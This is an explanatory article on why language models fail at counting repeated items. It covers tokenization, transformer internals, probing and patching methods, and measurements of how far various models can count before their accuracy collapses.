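# Why language models fail at counting and other sequential tasks: the internal mechanisms

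## What does counting require of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and repeatedly predicts the next small piece of it until it has produced a reply. Models that solve difficult mathematics problems still miscount rows of identical letters, which a person with a pencil could count at any length. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on rows like a, a, a, a. In every measurement that gave a clear limit, the model eventually lost count, at a median length of 50 items.

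Researchers care about counting because it is about the simplest case of a structure that many more useful tasks share. Keeping a bank balance through a list of payments and tracking which object is in which box as they are swapped both require a value that depends on every earlier step.

### One prompt, from text to answer

Dai and Fan ask the model, "How many occurrences of 'a' are in this sequence?" and then give the sequence, such as "a, a, a, a". In a separate instruction, they tell it to return only one integer.

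The network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens* (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. Here each letter and each comma is normally one token, so four items become seven tokens, but the right answer is still 4 because the task is to count items. Dai and Fan checked the token lengths for every tokenizer they used, in case one of them combined repeated characters into a single token.

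Nearly all current models then process the token IDs with the same design, called the transformer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as a set of columns, one per token. At the bottom of each column, the model uses the token's ID to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The vector in a column after a given layer is the *hidden state* at that position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. This growing sum, from bottom to top, is the *residual stream*. A *forward pass* is one run of the whole input through all the layers, ending in a prediction of the next token.

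Inside a layer, *attention heads* move information between columns. A head derives three smaller vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including i, turns the resulting scores into positive weights α that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j)=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

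Here d_k is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Information flows only from left to right, so the third a can receive it from the first and second but not the fourth.

An attention head's weights sum to one, so the head computes an average. The average of four identical vectors is the same as the average of forty, so the network cannot get a total by pooling the items alone. It must also use something that differs between short and long rows, such as the position information in each token or the share of a head's weight that falls on a token outside the row. For example, if a head spreads its weight evenly over the items and one other token, that token gets a fifth of the weight when there are four items and a tenth when there are nine.

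The second part of each layer, the *MLP block* (Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer), is a small network that transforms each position's hidden state separately, with the same weights at every position. It cannot bring in information from other positions, but it could turn "a fifth of the weight" into a representation of four.

After the last layer, the *output head* multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its *logit*. The answer depends only on the logits at the last position in the prompt, and the model prints 4 if the token "4" has the highest logit there. The model therefore has to move information about the total from the row to that position, in a form that gives "4" a higher logit than "3" or "5".

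### A count is a running state

Unlike counting, looking something up can depend on a single place in the text. For example, if a long text mentions that a meeting will take place in Lisbon and a model is asked where the meeting is, an attention head that puts most of its weight on "Lisbon" can copy the answer to the end of the prompt. Deleting nearly all the rest of the text would not change the answer.

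Deleting any single "a" from the row, though, changes the right answer. Dai and Fan note that each item adds to a total that no single item records. A model therefore can't recover the total from a small selection of tokens or from a summary of only half the row.

A quantity like this is a *state*. If c_k is the *running count*, the number of items up to and including the k-th, then c_0 = 0 and c_k = c_{k−1} + 1. The text doesn't mark the third a as the third, so the network has to compute this. The update rule is simple because every step does the same thing and the order of the steps makes no difference. When the task is to track objects that change places, the result depends on both what each step does and when it happens.

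The formula defines the quantity but does not specify how a network computes it. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, describe two possibilities. The network may keep a count that it updates at each item and reads out later, or it may sum over all the items at once when it has to answer. In some of their prompts, the list comes before the question. Since information only flows forwards, any running count the network forms while processing those items is formed before it has been asked to count.

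### Answering at once and writing the steps out

In an *immediate answer*, the number is the first thing the model produces. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) uses the strictest version, running the model for one forward pass and taking the most probable token as the answer. A number with several digits may need a few passes, one per token.

A language model has the same number of layers however long the list it is counting. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, tested open models with 28, 32 and 62 layers. A longer list adds columns, and so more total computation, but no more sequential steps. If a network passed the count from each item to the next, one at a time, each pass would take a layer, and the 28-layer model would run out of layers around the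 28th item. A network doesn't have to count this way, because attention can draw on many positions at once. Still, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute the failures on long lists to limited depth.

A *chain of thought* gets around the model's fixed depth. The model writes text before its answer, and each new token joins the input to the next forward pass. A number that existed only as a pattern in the upper layers becomes a token, which re-enters at the bottom of the network, where all the layers of later passes can use it. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares having a model complete "Total:" with a number straight away against having it first write out the items it has found. Some models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, can do both with the same weights.

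Written notes help only if the model can find its place again. The items in Shan and colleagues' texts are records about cities, so a list of the records already found shows the model where to resume. The note "17 so far" is nearly useless in a row of identical letters, because nothing in the text distinguishes the 17th "a" from the 18th. Dai and Fan treat this as the difference between counting identical items and most long tasks. Copying the row with a number beside each letter may not help either, since the model then has to stop copying at exactly the right place.

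### Five tasks that share a name

Studies of counting in language models use at least five different tasks.

| Task | Example | Answer | What the network has to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | a, a, a, a | 4 | Nothing tells one item from another |
| Different words | [the, quick, brown, fox] | 4 | Unlike tokens must each add one |
| Letters inside a word | The number of 'i's in 'distribution' | 3 | The input contains no separate letters |
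| Records in a long text | City-score records scattered through an essay | The number of records | Most of the text is irrelevant |
| Characters in a line | Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | Each token adds its own length |

The word list comes from *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), which uses short lists of 3 to 15 items. In their main tests, Shan and colleagues scatter up to 20 records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, so a wrong total may mean only that the model missed a record, which is a failure of search as much as of counting.

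The last task in the table differs from the others because nobody asks the model for the number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. If the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long. A space and the word "fathers" would bring it to 42, so the next token should be a line break. To predict that, the network has to track the length of the line, infer the width from earlier lines and allow for the length of a word that has not appeared yet. Its count can be slightly off. If it had counted 33 characters, it would still have broken the line in the same place.

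Findings from one of these tasks need not hold for another, even a similar one. In a 2025 study of counting mechanisms, Hasani and colleagues took the hidden state of a single list item, inserted it into a nearly blank counting prompt and recorded which number the model (Qwen2.5 7B) then rated most likely. With the ninth item from a row of identical words, the model gave the number 9 a probability of 84%. With the ninth item from a list of different words, the probability was 12%, about the same as a random guess among nine numbers. Hasani and colleagues call the pattern for mixed lists "slightly weaker", which seems to understate the difference. The results for the two kinds of list are indistinguishable up to the third item, then diverge quickly.

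Dai and Fan's accuracy figures are consistent with this. They gave six open models sequences in which the item to count appeared among other items, and asked for an immediate answer. The models were right between 10% and 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably when all the items were alike. A mechanism found with identical items therefore still needs to be tested on mixed sequences.

### Letters and tokenization

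The best-known counting failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which language models did "until recently", according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The usual explanation is tokenization. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from chunks of text that occur often. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The network receives an ID for each chunk, and the ID for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains two r's.

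Tokenization makes counting letters harder but not impossible, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows with a short proof. The number of r's in a word equals the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens, so if a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the total is 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. Counting letters therefore depends partly on whether the network has learned how its tokens are spelled. The proof doesn't establish whether training produces these stored counts, which is an empirical question.

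Language models can be very bad at counting letters. Datta and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters on questions whose answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and their accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing. On *CharBench* (2025), a test of letter counting and letter positions, models averaged 50.3%. Their counting accuracy was strongly related to how many times the letter occurred, and less so to how the tokenizer had split the word. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that tokenization isn't the whole problem and that adding up the occurrences is also hard, even within a single word.

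The tokenization explanation looks even weaker for the other tasks. Ait Hou and colleagues included lists of random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven of their models counted the random strings better than the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. They acknowledge that random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the comparison does not completely rule out tokenization as a cause. The plain row of a's is stronger evidence against it, because models lose count there even though tokenization hides none of the items.

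### Two explanations of a wrong count

Suppose a model answers 12 when there are 13 items. Perhaps no hidden state contained 13, or perhaps one did and the output head still gave "12" the higher logit. The second case is a *delivery failure*, in which the network contains the right count but does not output it.

Ait Hou and colleagues place two familiar accounts under the first explanation, one based on tokenization and the other on attention that spreads too thinly over long lists. If these accounts fully explained the failures, different models should make similar errors on the same lists, and counting should get worse when items are split into more tokens. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues argue for the second explanation for single-digit counts in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*. They trace the count through the network and locate the failure in the final step, where the hidden state is converted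 into logits.

The two explanations call for different fixes. A small change near the output might be enough if the model computes the count but fails to output it, but adjusting the last few layers cannot recover a count that never formed. Researchers usually can't tell which failure occurred from wrong answers alone, so they have to examine the hidden states, for instance by training a simple model to predict the count from them (a probe) or by swapping states between two runs (patching).

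An error may also fall between failing to form a count and failing to output it. A network may carry the exact total for short rows but only a rough magnitude for long ones. If its hidden states only narrow the total down to somewhere between 48 and 53, the network has formed an approximate count, but even a perfect output head could not always produce the right number from it.

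## How can a count be read from a model's internal activity, and what does the reading prove?

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, none of them labeled as a count. To find out whether it contains a count, researchers either try to predict the count from the hidden state or change the hidden state and check whether the model's answer changes. Many claims that a model "knows" a count it fails to report are based on prediction, which is the easier method but can mislead in subtle ways.

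### Fitting a linear probe

A *linear probe* turns a hidden state h into an estimate of the count:

$$\hat c = w\cdot h + b$$

To build one, a researcher runs the model on rows of many lengths, saves the hidden state from the same place in every run (say, the last token of the prompt after layer 10) and records the true count c beside it. The model itself stays frozen. The researcher then finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

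$$\sum_i (c_i-w\cdot h_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. This method is *ridge regression*. Repeating the regression at every layer shows where in the network the count is readable.

Some probes are classifiers instead. Datta and colleagues multiply the hidden state by a matrix with one row per possible count and pick the count whose row gives the highest score. Such a classifier can't output a count that was missing from its training data, whereas a ridge probe can.

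Testing the probe on new data is essential because a hidden state has far more dimensions than a counting experiment has counts. Without the penalty, the probe can fit every training count exactly, even if the counts have been randomly shuffled. Dai and Fan therefore give no weight to a good score on the training data. They set aside every prompt with a given count, fit the probe on the other counts and test it on the prompts they set aside.

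Shuffling the counts among the prompts and refitting the probe is also a useful check by itself, because it shows how well the probe can score when the counts are unrelated to the model's activity. Dai and Fan used this check on a probe for the last digit of the count. In the later layers of five models, the probe got the digit right 33% to 85% of the time, compared with at most 15% to 22% after shuffling.

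In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check called the *control task*, which gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising words, so they subtract its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference *selectivity*. Datta and colleagues chose not to use control tasks for letter counts because none of their test words appear in the training data, so memorised labels would be useless. That seems right about memorisation, but it doesn't deal with correlated properties. Words with three i's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that only picked up word length would also beat chance on new words.

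### A high R² can go with wrong integers

The usual score for a ridge probe is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(c_i-\hat c_i)^2}{\sum_i(c_i-\bar c)^2}$$

where c̄ is the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. *Rounded exact match* is stricter: it is the share of estimates that give the right count when rounded to the nearest integer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and training on other counts has produced the weights (20, −5) and the offset 2. For the first row of the table, the estimate is 20 × 0.50 − 5 × 0.26 + 2 = 10.7.

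| True count | Hidden state (invented) | Estimate | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.50, 0.26) | 10.7 | 11 |
| 20 | (0.92, 0.12) | 19.8 | 20 |
| 30 | (1.40, 0.16) | 29.2 | 29 |
| 40 | (1.96, 0.08) | 40.8 | 41 |
| 50 | (2.40, −0.06) | 50.3 | 50 |

The squared errors add up to 1.9, and the squared distances from the average count add up to 1,000. R² is therefore 0.998, yet three of the five rounded answers are wrong.

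This happens because R² compares the errors with the spread of the counts, while rounding compares them with half an item. If a test uses each count from 1 to N once, the variance of the counts is (N² − 1)/12, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{(1-R^2)\,\frac{N^2-1}{12}}$$

For counts up to 50, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 1.4 items. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the estimate gives the right count only about 27% of the time. Even an R² of 0.999 raises this to only 73%.

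The same R² implies a much smaller error when the counts span a short range. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, fitted ridge probes to 13 prompts that repeated a word 3 to 15 times, leaving out one prompt at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Over 13 consecutive counts, that implies a typical error below 0.4 items, so rounding the probe's estimate would usually give the correct count.

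Dai and Fan tested longer rows in six larger models. R² on held-out counts ranged from 0.94 to 0.999, but typical errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items and were greater than half an item in most of the places they probed. Within the range where each model normally counts correctly, rounding the reading from its best layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. The share of exact counts fell by 20 to 50 percentage points from the first layer they probed to the last. Most of that decline would not be visible from an R² close to 1.

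### Count, length and position

In a row of identical items, the count determines both the length of the row and the position of the last item, so a probe that predicts one of these will predict the others equally well. Even a perfect score on such rows therefore can't show that the network represents the number of items rather than how far into the text it is.

Venkatesh's probes may also be detecting position rather than count. The probe fails at the embedding layer, before any attention, with an R² of −0.17, and Venkatesh infers that the count emerges during the network's computation. But Llama models bring in position information through attention instead of adding it to the embeddings as the textbook transformer does, so position would also be unreadable at the embedding layer and could become readable right after it. The comparison lists of different words don't rule this out, because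 count and length are equal there too.

One way to separate count from length is to add an item that shouldn't be counted. Venkatesh gave five models a list of nine "apple"s with one "banana" in the middle and asked for the number of apples. All five got this wrong when spaces separated the words, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list. This suggests that success on lists of only apples can come partly from length, though Qwen2.5-3B wasn't simply reporting length, since it answered 0 when every word was "banana".

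Dai and Fan ran a more systematic control inside the network. They placed a target item k times in a sequence of total length L, varied k and L independently, and fitted separate probes for the two. Count was readable with an R² between 0.70 and 0.99 and length with an R² between 0.37 and 1.00, depending on the model. They then compared the directions of the two weight vectors:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{w_{\text{count}}\cdot w_{\text{length}}}{\lVert w_{\text{count}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{length}}\rVert}$$

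A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the other readout. The absolute cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. Dai and Fan call the directions nearly orthogonal, which is fair for most of that range, although 0.42 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

This is good evidence that the networks carry some information about the number of targets, k, beyond the length of the text, L. It doesn't show that they keep an exact count, because at any fixed length k also rises with the proportion of targets, k/L, an average that an attention head can compute. The probes gave the exact count only 19% to 29% of the time, and were within one item 43% to 86% of the time.

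The models also did not make good use of the information. Their immediate answers on these sequences were right only 10% to 48% of the time. The probe gave the exact count more often than the model did for three of the six models and less often for the other three, so these results are weak evidence that the models hold an exact count they don't report. They are stronger evidence for an unreported estimate, because for four models the probe was within one item of the correct count more often than the model was, by 12 to 55 percentage points.

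Dai and Fan also report that probes fitted on identical items did not transfer to the mixed sequences. Either those probes relied partly on sequence length, or the networks encode the count differently when distractors are present. Either way, a direction found on rows of a's is not a general "count direction".

Probes can also fail outside the range of their training data. If the training set contains 16 and 18, predicting 17 only requires interpolation, and a gentle curve in the hidden states is close enough to straight for the probe to work. Dai and Fan extended their probes to rows slightly too long for each model to count. At the earliest layer they probed, the estimate rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per added item in five models, and by 0.06 in the sixth. The probe alone can't show whether the hidden states respond less to each new item or continue to change in a direction the probe never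 learned.

### Reading without count labels

The *logit lens* avoids fitting anything. It applies the model's own output head to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there:

$$\text{logits}_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

W_U is the output head's matrix, and Norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before it. If the token "12" gets the highest logit at layer 14, the researcher reads 12 as the model's provisional answer at that layer. Datta and colleagues apply the lens twice in each layer, before the attention heads and before the MLP block, to tell which of the two shifted the prediction.

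The lens has no trainable weights, so it can't learn to count from the researcher's labels, but it only picks up information that is already in the form the output head uses. When Venkatesh gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of ten apples, the lens produced no number tokens before layer 13 of 16, although the linear probe had worked since layer 1. Looking only at the logits of number tokens forces the lens to choose a number, but the result may be close to noise. In this model, the forced reading went from 5 to 3 to 12 across layers 11 and 12.

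A *sparse autoencoder* takes a different approach, breaking hidden states down into parts without being told what to look for. It is a small network that encodes each hidden state as a long list of *features* f and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

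$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The list of features is usually much longer than the hidden state, but the penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. Implementations also constrain the size of W_d's columns, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns to compensate. A researcher then looks at which inputs activate each feature. If a feature is active for rows of 10 to 15 items and inactive otherwise, it may represent part of a count.

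The autoencoder is trained without count labels, so it is less likely to produce a count feature by fitting noise. But the feature has to be named afterwards, and one that is active for rows of 10 to 15 identical items could equally be tracking length. The autoencoder may also fail to reconstruct some of the information in the hidden state, so failing to find a count feature doesn't prove that the hidden state contains no count.

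### Changing the hidden state

All of these methods show what someone can read from the network. To learn what the network itself uses, researchers have to intervene.

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run into another. Datta and colleagues pair a clean prompt, such as one asking for the number of a's in "apple", with a corrupted one that asks for the number of p's. They score every run by how strongly it favours the clean prompt's answer, here "1". The score Δ is the logit of that token minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong tokens. They run the corrupted prompt, replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the clean run, let the rest of the network continue and compute

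$$\text{restoration score}=\frac{\Delta_p-\Delta_0}{\Delta_1-\Delta_0}$$

The subscripts 1, 0 and p stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. For example, if Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer.

Datta and colleagues only use pairs in which Δ is positive in the clean run and more than 0.5 higher than in the corrupted run. This keeps the denominator away from zero, but it selects prompts on which the model already favours the right answer, so the scores are less informative about its mistakes.

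The effect of a patch depends on where it goes. Replacing the whole final hidden state at the last position must transfer the answer, because the output head receives nothing else. Patching one early state may not change the answer even if that state matters, since later layers can recover the information from other positions. CountScope, a method from Hasani and colleagues, uses nearly blank prompts, so later layers have little else to recover the information from.

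*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and checks how the model's output changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, as Venkatesh did with an MLP block that appeared to introduce wrong answers. The model's answer changed, so the block does affect the answer. To show that the block had been hiding the right count, an experiment must also find that the right count appears once the block is removed. Later layers may never normally receive a zero from that component, so they may produce errors for unrelated reasons. Replacing the component's output with its average over many prompts reduces that risk.

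*Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the size of the push. With a linear probe, one can also set the readout to a target count t:

$$h'=h+\frac{t-\hat c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

By construction, the probe now reads t. If the network uses the same direction, its answer should move towards t as well.

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, so steering experiments need controls. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) includes such controls for a different task, in which models judge whether a candidate answer is right. When the possible answers were Yes and No, adding the direction that predicts a positive judgment made the verdict more positive in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, had essentially no effect. The result held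 in 13 of 14 combinations when the options were B and A instead, which makes it unlikely that the push only favoured the word "Yes".

When Dai and Fan edited the count direction at the final token to read as a different count, however, the models' answers almost never changed. But shifting the count across all the item positions, halfway up the network, changed the answers of three of the six models. A probe can therefore read a count accurately at a place where the network doesn't use it.

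### Does a readable answer mean that the model knows it?

A probe can be more accurate than the model. *RepProbe* (2026) reports this for models that count repeated actions in videos. The probe was far more accurate than the output head, although both are linear and received the same final hidden state. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe had learned from 1,000 labelled clips to choose among 20 counts, whereas the output head has to serve every task the model performs.

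In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the most detailed case against treating such gaps between probe and answer as hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, so the model seemed to have knowledge that its answers didn't show.

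But the model's own logits already contained most of this information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES and found that this margin ranked the pairs correctly 89% of the time. The margin was always positive, so the model always answered YES. Subtracting one fitted constant from the margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's remaining advantage over the margin was under one percentage point.

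They also tested what a probe could learn from the text alone. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than the hidden states did. They recommend checking claims based on probes against two baselines taken from the model's output, the margin itself and the output after correcting for the model's general bias towards one answer. For counting, the equivalent correction would be a separate one for each number token. This might recover some answers that now look hidden, but it couldn't help if the logits had lost the order of the counts.

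Probes on other models provide another baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes on that model's own hidden states did no better than probes on the hidden states of different models. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the questions are in general. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that models get the same questions right so often that any private knowledge a model has about its own correctness is hard to detect.

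A probe may also pick up the token that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe on Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states during a logic puzzle had 71% accuracy at predicting which answer option the model would mention next. Its accuracy at predicting the final answer was only 17%, which is worse than guessing. Some of these hidden states may come from after the model had named its answer, which weakens the result, but the same problem applies to counting. A probe at the last token of the prompt reads the hidden state just before the answer. When the model counts correctly, the true count and the number it is about to write are the same, so only prompts that the model gets wrong can show which of the two the probe is picking up.

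## How far do current models count before they fail?

Explanations of counting differ most in the errors they predict, so researchers need to know where errors begin. Each model usually miscounts rows of identical items beyond a fairly definite length. Dai and Fan measured this length for each of their 205 models, testing some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements.

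### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan start with a row of one item and add one item at a time. They ask the model for the count once at each length, with tools such as code execution switched off. They take the last whole number in the reply as the answer and mark it correct only if it exactly matches the number of items, so a rough estimate isn't enough to do well.

The first length a model gets wrong would be a poor measure of its limit. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave a correct answer at some length above its first error, so that error is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan instead fit two success rates to the whole record, p₁ up to some length τ and p₂ beyond it, and require that p₁ > ½ > p₂. The *counting capacity* is the τ that makes the record most likely. For a cut after the first k of n lengths, with c₁ right answers below the cut and c₂ above it, the log-likelihood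 is

$$\ln\left[\hat p_1^{\,c_1}\,(1-\hat p_1)^{k-c_1}\times\hat p_2^{\,c_2}\,(1-\hat p_2)^{n-k-c_2}\right]$$

where p̂₁ = c₁/k and p̂₂ = c₂/(n − k).

Suppose a model is right on every length up to 40 except 23, and wrong on every length from 41 to 60 except 50. Cutting the record after 40 gives success rates of 39/40 before the cut and 1/20 after it, with a log-likelihood of −8.6. Cutting after 22, just before the first error, gives −26.3, because it puts 17 correct answers on the failing side. A single success rate for the whole record gives −38.2. Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if it improves on the single rate by more than ln n, which is 4.1 here. The cut at 40 meets this condition, so the capacity is 40.

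A model can't reach a large capacity by guessing. If it picked at random from four numbers around the right answer, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting more than half of the first 49 lengths right.

Five repeat scans of OpenAI's o3 measured its counting capacity at between 101 and 103. Other models vary more, and Dai and Fan warn that a single scan can differ by 20% to 30% from other scans of the same model. The difference between a capacity of 90 in one model and 110 in another is therefore not meaningful.

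Capacity is still stable enough to help identify a model. Dai and Fan tested a reseller's service under eight Claude names and measured a capacity of 460 to 480 each time, although the capacities they list for the models with those names range from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that a single model was answering under all the Claude names.

### Long context windows, short counts

The median model can count 50 items before it fails. The highest count is 627, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, while the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reaches only 2. A row of 627 items normally takes 1,253 tokens, less than 1% of the 200,000 tokens that Claude Opus 4 accepts as input (its context window).

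Dai and Fan also group the results by the year each model came out:

| Release year | Models | Median capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

Models' context windows have grown much faster than their counting capacity. From 2023 to 2026, the median context window grew about 80-fold while median capacity rose 1.6-fold, but this comparison is less reliable because the 2023 figures come from only four models. Since 2024, context windows have grown about eightfold and capacity has doubled.

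These medians include only the scans that ended in wrong answers. In most of the others, the model reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens before it failed at counting, so the result is a lower bound on its capacity. Most of these scans were run with reasoning on. Among the 77 models that Dai and Fan could compare with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero.

Newer models often count worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 all reached between 573 and 627. Opus 4.7 dropped to about 157, and Opus 5 scored 132 with reasoning and 179 without. Dai and Fan point out that the price stayed the same from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, and conclude that Anthropic had not switched to a smaller, cheaper model. But price is at best weak evidence of a model's size. OpenAI's models show a similar decline, from 208 for GPT-5.4 to 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without reasoning.

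Larger models tend to count further. Among the 103 models whose size is public, the correlation between total parameters and capacity is 0.69. One exception is Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters but reaches 54 without reasoning, the same as Muse Glimmer with 30 billion.

### Accuracy collapses within a few dozen items

Repeat scans are better evidence of how suddenly a model fails than the two-rate fit, which would place a boundary even in a gentle decline. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five times each around the boundary, pooled the answers and averaged them over neighbouring lengths. For the nine models with a measurable width, accuracy fell from at least 0.8 to at most 0.2 over a median of 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell that far between 205 and 216 items. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most gradual drop relative to its capacity, between 93 and 134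 items.

The real drop is probably even steeper. Averaging over five lengths on either side would spread an instantaneous drop across seven items, and pooling scans with slightly different boundaries blurs it further. The measured drop for GPT-5 and o3 spanned only nine items, so averaging and pooling account for almost all of its width.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 80% at 205 items to 20% by 216, which is hard to reconcile with a count that slowly becomes less precise. Suppose a model's internal estimate has bell-curve errors and the model reports the nearest whole number. Its accuracy is 80% when the typical error is 0.39 items and 20% when it is 1.97 items, about five times as large. If the error grew in proportion to the length of the row, accuracy would not fall to 20% until about 1,000 items.

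However, models have no sharp limit on how high they can count. Near the boundary, repeat scans agreed on whether a model counted a given length correctly about as often as expected by chance, given its average accuracy. A model may therefore count 100 items correctly in one scan and incorrectly in the next, even though the boundary hardly moves.

### Missing hundreds and favourite numbers

Many wrong answers are off by a round amount. Dai and Fan tested Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at odd lengths up to 479. Of its 56 replies past its boundary, 47 were wrong, and 32 of those were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56. When they asked for the last digit alone, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths. It evidently kept precise information about the row even when its count was 100 too low.

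Smaller models can make the same kind of error on a smaller scale. When Gemma 4 26B answered immediately, its most common error was an answer exactly ten too low.

Other wrong answers are round numbers that models give for rows of many different lengths. In an earlier version of the study, the most common was 500. Such an answer gives little information about the row's length, whereas an answer of 197 for a row of 297 gives a lot, since only the first digit is wrong. These two kinds of error may well have different causes, and an explanation of counting has to account for both.

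One possible cause of the missing hundred is a slip in writing the number, since 197 and 297 differ by a single digit. Dai and Fan tested this by asking for the answer in words and as four spaced digits, such as "0 2 9 7". The error persisted in both formats:

| Answer format for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Errors past the boundary | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary number | 47 | 32 |
| Words | 62 | 31 |
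| Spaced digits | 58 | 42 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 and "0 1 9 9" for 299, so it must have lost the hundred before writing its final answer. It could have done so in its reasoning text, which has a median length of 1,800 tokens, for instance by skipping a block of items. None of the models that answered immediately in this test counted far enough to make errors of a hundred items, so the test doesn't show whether they would lose a hundred in the same way.

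The answer format also made little difference to capacity. Across seven models, capacity when answering in words was 0.80 to 1.28 times capacity when answering in ordinary numbers, with a median ratio of 1.00.

Across all the scans, 8.6% of replies broke the instruction to return a single integer, and these were concentrated at lengths the model could no longer count. More than half of these replies were blank, mostly because the model had run out of output tokens. In others, the model started counting aloud or copied the row back.

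### Changing the letter or the separator

A general procedure for counting items should work equally well whatever the items are and whatever separates them. Dai and Fan tried eleven versions of the row on 16 models, changing the repeated item (to "b", "aa", Greek letters or Chinese characters) or the separator. These are some of the resulting capacities:

| Model | a, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, vertical bar | a, section sign (§) |
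|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 5 can count up to 89 commas but only 19 section signs, while switching from commas to section signs barely affects Gemini 3.7 Flash. Llama 4 Maverick can count up to 55 "a"s but only 5 "aa"s.

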